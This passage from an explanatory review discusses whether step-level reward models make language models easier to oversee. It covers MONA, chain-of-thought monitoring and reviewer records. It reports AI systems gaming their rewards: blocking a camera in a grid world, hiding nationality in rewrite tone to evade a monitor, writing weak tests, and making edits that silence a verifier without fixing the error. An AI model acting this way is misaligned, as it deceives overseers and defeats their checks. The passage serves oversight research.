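| Song and colleagues (text feedback) | no, varied only in training | unclear | yes | unclear | partly, from stories to other writing | unclear |
| Kumar and colleagues (SCoRe) | no | yes | yes, all rewards are outcome rewards | no outside verifier | unclear | yes |
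| Ma and colleagues (*S2R*) | unclear | unclear | yes | no outside verifier | unclear | unclear |

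## Does training on step-level feedback make a model easier to oversee?

Some researchers favour step-level feedback because they think it makes a model safer. If people approve each step of a model's work, they don't have to rely on a final result that the model could have faked. Other researchers worry that rewarding a model's reasoning for looking sound will teach it to hide the parts that a supervisor most needs to see.

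### The case for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun make the argument in *The spectrum* (2022), from Ought, a research organisation that builds AI tools for reasoning. They describe two reasons to trust a system: it has produced good results in the past, or people understand its parts and why they should work together. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope for the second reason, because they had no track record of similar telescopes to rely on.

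Stuhlmüller and Byun see two advantages in supervising the process. First, it works when the outcome is unavailable. Nobody can yet score a forecast of a vaccine's effects in 30 years, but a person can check the reasoning behind it today. Second, it removes a reason to cheat. An outcome measure only approximates what people want, and a capable system may find it easier to tamper with a sensor than to do the task. If training never rewards the measured outcome, the system gains nothing by tampering, which Stuhlmüller and Byun call "safety by construction".

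They also expect strong pressure in the other direction. Training a whole system on one overall metric can almost always improve that metric, but it changes what the parts do until nobody can interpret them separately.

Lightman and colleagues applied the argument to language models. They call process supervision "inherently safer" and say it has a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance developers give up by using a safer method, so a negative one means the safer method also performs better. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a post about the same study, makes the claim conditional on the results holding outside mathematics.

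The evidence for a negative alignment tax is narrow even within mathematics. *Let's Verify Step by Step* used its PRM only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. It showed that step labels can improve answer selection without reducing accuracy, but not that a model can be trained on step scores without reducing accuracy. Later attempts to train on PRM scores gave mixed results. In the PURE experiments, PRM rewards alone roughly matched final-answer rewards until the policy began to exploit them, and in *VeriGate* the ungated PRM did worse than a plain answer check.

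### What the argument assumes

People have to be able to judge the steps. That is easy for the coat problem but much harder for olympiad solutions, where the initial three ProcessBench annotators often disagreed about the first error. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer.

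The written steps also have to produce the answer. Stuhlmüller and Byun had in mind systems built from separate components, each with a job that people understand. A language model that writes four steps is still a single network, and it may have computed the answer before writing any of them. Qwen2.5-72B-Math did something similar when it made up steps to reach a reference answer.

A tester could check whether the policy uses its written steps by altering one. In the coat draft, step 3 gives the tax as 8 and step 4 gives the price as 68. If the tester changes the 8 to a 7 and lets the policy continue, step 4 should give 67. If the policy still writes 68, the price probably didn't come from the written step. The policy might also have corrected the altered number, so the tester would need to look for signs of that. If the steps don't affect the answer, a person who approves them learns little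 about how the policy reached it.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned process supervision into a specific training method. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats MONA as another name for the same idea. The letters stand for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits it only with rewards assigned to the action itself:

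$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \ge i} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

Here γ is a discount that can shrink later rewards, *r<sup>I</sup>* is the immediate reward, and *r<sup>A</sup>* is an overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The policy can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

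Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the difference in a small grid world. An agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent gets 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move. If it first pushes a box in front of the camera, it can put both boxes in the hole. If the intended route takes 10 moves and the one that blocks the camera takes 25, the totals are 0.90 and 1.75, so ordinary reinforcement learning favours blocking the camera.

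Under MONA, the blocking move carries a penalty of 0.01, and the later reward for the second box doesn't count towards it, so the agent will learn the move only if the overseer approves of it. In the experiment, the fully myopic agent never learned to block the camera, while agents that optimised over a longer horizon did. When the team added noise to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still didn't cheat.

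A second experiment used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to review invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality always predicted it.

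With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had hidden nationality in the tone of its rewrites. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the rewrite described her finances favourably. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the rewrite stressed how little disposable income she had. Changing nationalities in this way greatly reduced the accuracy of the model's decisions, which confirms that it was using nationality.

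With MONA, the same rewards produced a model that scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The only change was that the reward for the decision was no longer used to train the rewrite.

In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, but the model still put the information in the tone. The experiment therefore doesn't support the claim that the penalty taught the model to hide nationality. The team suspects that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

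### Why a PRM trained on eventual success is different

MONA's approval must be independent of what actually happens after the action. This excludes many PRMs. Math-Shepherd's labels come from sampled continuations, so its scores depend on later results even if training credits each step only with its own score. DM-PRM also fails the requirement, because its scoring model's input includes whether the episode succeeded.

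Farquhar and colleagues tested this kind of score on the loan task. They replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a rollout, in which a frozen copy of a model made the loan decision from the rewrite. The policy being trained then learned to put nationality back into the tone, because the frozen model responded to it. Crediting each action only with its own score didn't prevent this, because the score carried information about the outcome.

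The distinction matters when a policy can get a good measured result in a way people would reject, but it matters little for the coat problem, where 66 is the result people want. A PRM trained on human judgments of each step comes closer to MONA, as long as training doesn't add later scores to a step's credit.

MONA doesn't prevent a policy from exploiting a PRM's mistaken score on a single action. The PURE policy that learned to answer "Thank you" got its high score immediately, so myopic training would have rewarded it too. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit that people can evaluate accurately, but that only helps if the evaluation is in fact accurate.

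MONA's developers also expect it to reduce capability, which conflicts with the idea of a negative alignment tax. A MONA policy would be unlikely to learn a move like AlphaGo's Move 37, which at first looked like a blunder to expert Go players. They thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the systems of early 2025.

Whether MONA reduces performance also depends on what researchers measure. In a third experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote tests that were correct but too simple, and code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it received less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

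### Scoring the answer or scoring the private reasoning

Many recent models write a long chain of thought before their final answer. Developers use a monitor, often another language model, to read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is easier to catch than one that doesn't.

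Rewarding reasoning that looks sound encourages the policy to leave out reasoning that doesn't. According to OpenAI, training a chain of thought directly to meet particular criteria doesn't stop all misbehaviour and can make a model hide its intent.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning on its most advanced models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. This guideline applies to training, so a monitor could still read the reasoning for other purposes.

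Developers who mean to keep a model's reasoning hidden from graders can expose it by accident. OpenAI's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* acknowledges that graders had seen some chains of thought during the training of released models. The company fixed the faulty reward pathways and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become less useful to monitors. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis. A limited amount of grading may therefore do little damage, but that isn't evidence that sustained training on step scores would be harmless. OpenAI has released a set of monitorability tests that researchers could run before and after such training.

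The arguments for and against scoring steps often concern different text:

| Argument | Text it concerns |
|---|---|
| Ought, for supervising process | steps of a task that people can inspect |
| Lightman and colleagues, for step labels | a written solution that was also the policy's visible reasoning |
| Farquhar and colleagues, for MONA | actions, including text passed to a later step |
| OpenAI, against grading the chain of thought | reasoning written before the submitted answer |

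The conflict is sharpest for Lightman and colleagues, who counted it as an advantage that process supervision "directly rewards an aligned chain-of-thought". Their policy had no separate private reasoning, so a step score applied to both its work and its thinking. In its guideline, OpenAI now advises against rewarding a current reasoning model's private text in this way.

A developer can avoid the direct conflict by having the PRM score only the submitted solution and leaving the chain of thought to the monitor. This gives up part of the benefit of PRMs, because credit assignment is hardest in reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of tokens, and most of those tokens are in the private chain of thought. The separation is also incomplete, because the same weights produce both texts, so training on one may change the other.

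A PRM that checks arithmetic may be less risky than a grader that penalises suspicious thoughts. Marking "tax is 10% of 80" as wrong encourages better arithmetic, and there is no intention behind the error that the policy could learn to hide. But a learned PRM can reward text that only looks like correct reasoning. PURE's policy, for example, talked about its approach and never solved the problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much scoring private reasoning only for correctness affects what a monitor can detect.

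### Edits that only satisfy the verifier

Suppose training rewards an editor when the PRM stops flagging step 3 of the coat draft. Correcting the tax should achieve that, but other edits might achieve it too:

| New version of step 3 | Why the flag might disappear | Is the fault gone? |
|---|---|---|
| "Tax is 10% of 60, which is 6." | the step is right | yes, once step 4 gives 66 |
| "The tax comes to 8." | the line no longer shows the wrong base | no |
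| "Assume the shop taxes the original price, so tax is 8." | the 8 follows from the assumption | no, the edit changed the problem |
| No separate step, only "With tax, the price is 68." | the PRM has no tax calculation to check | no |

A good PRM would reject the last three. A weaker one might accept some of them, and training would then reinforce those. Removing the visible sign of an error may be easier for the editor than fixing a step it can't reliably solve. There seem to be no measurements of how often trained editors do this.

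Farquhar and colleagues describe a similar problem in code. A model with access to the test cases can write a program that checks for each one and returns the expected output. MONA doesn't prevent this or the evasive edits in the table, because the model can do either in a single action.

MONA could remove the incentive that SCoRe's bonus gives a policy to make an error deliberately and then fix it. If each attempt received only its own reward, a deliberately wrong first attempt would lose 1 point of reward and gain nothing from the later bonus.

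The editor's private reasoning could be the best evidence of an evasive edit. For example, the editor might write there that the flag will disappear if it leaves out the 80. If a grader penalised that sentence, the editor could learn to omit it and still make the edit. It is safer to score only the submitted drafts and edits, and to keep the reasoning for a monitor that has no influence on the reward.

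### Records that would let a reviewer tell

The final draft alone may not show which kind of edit took place. "The tax comes to 8" could be an editor's attempt to remove a flag or just the policy's normal style. A reviewer would need to see:

- the complete draft before and after each edit, with the changed lines marked;
- the verifier's exact feedback, its scores on both versions, and which version of the verifier produced them;
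- every rejected edit, since five rewordings of the same wrong number suggest that the editor was searching for one that passed;
- scores from a second verifier that played no part in training, and the result of any answer check or test that the editor couldn't see;
- the private reasoning, with confirmation that no grader scored it.

The editing model should explain its changes in a separate file. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that researchers at Oxford and SaferAI found that reviewers tend to accept an agent's stated intent when its explanation comes with the code. Reviewers could avoid some of this influence by judging the changed lines before reading the explanation. If the model also writes the tests, someone else needs to check them, because a model can overlook the same problems in its tests as in its edits.

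The records also need protection from later changes. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof storage for agent transcripts, such as accounts where each record can be written only once.

People can't read all of this. Help Net Security reports that human reviewers of Anthropic's internal coding agents get through roughly thirty summaries a week. A program could pick out the edits most worth reading, such as those where the flag disappeared but either the flagged step's result or the final answer stayed the same. In the coat draft, that rule would catch every edit that keeps the 8 or the 68. It would also catch some good edits, because the right response to a false alarm is to make the step clearer without changing its result. The reviewer would still have to work out the tax to tell the good edits from the bad ones.
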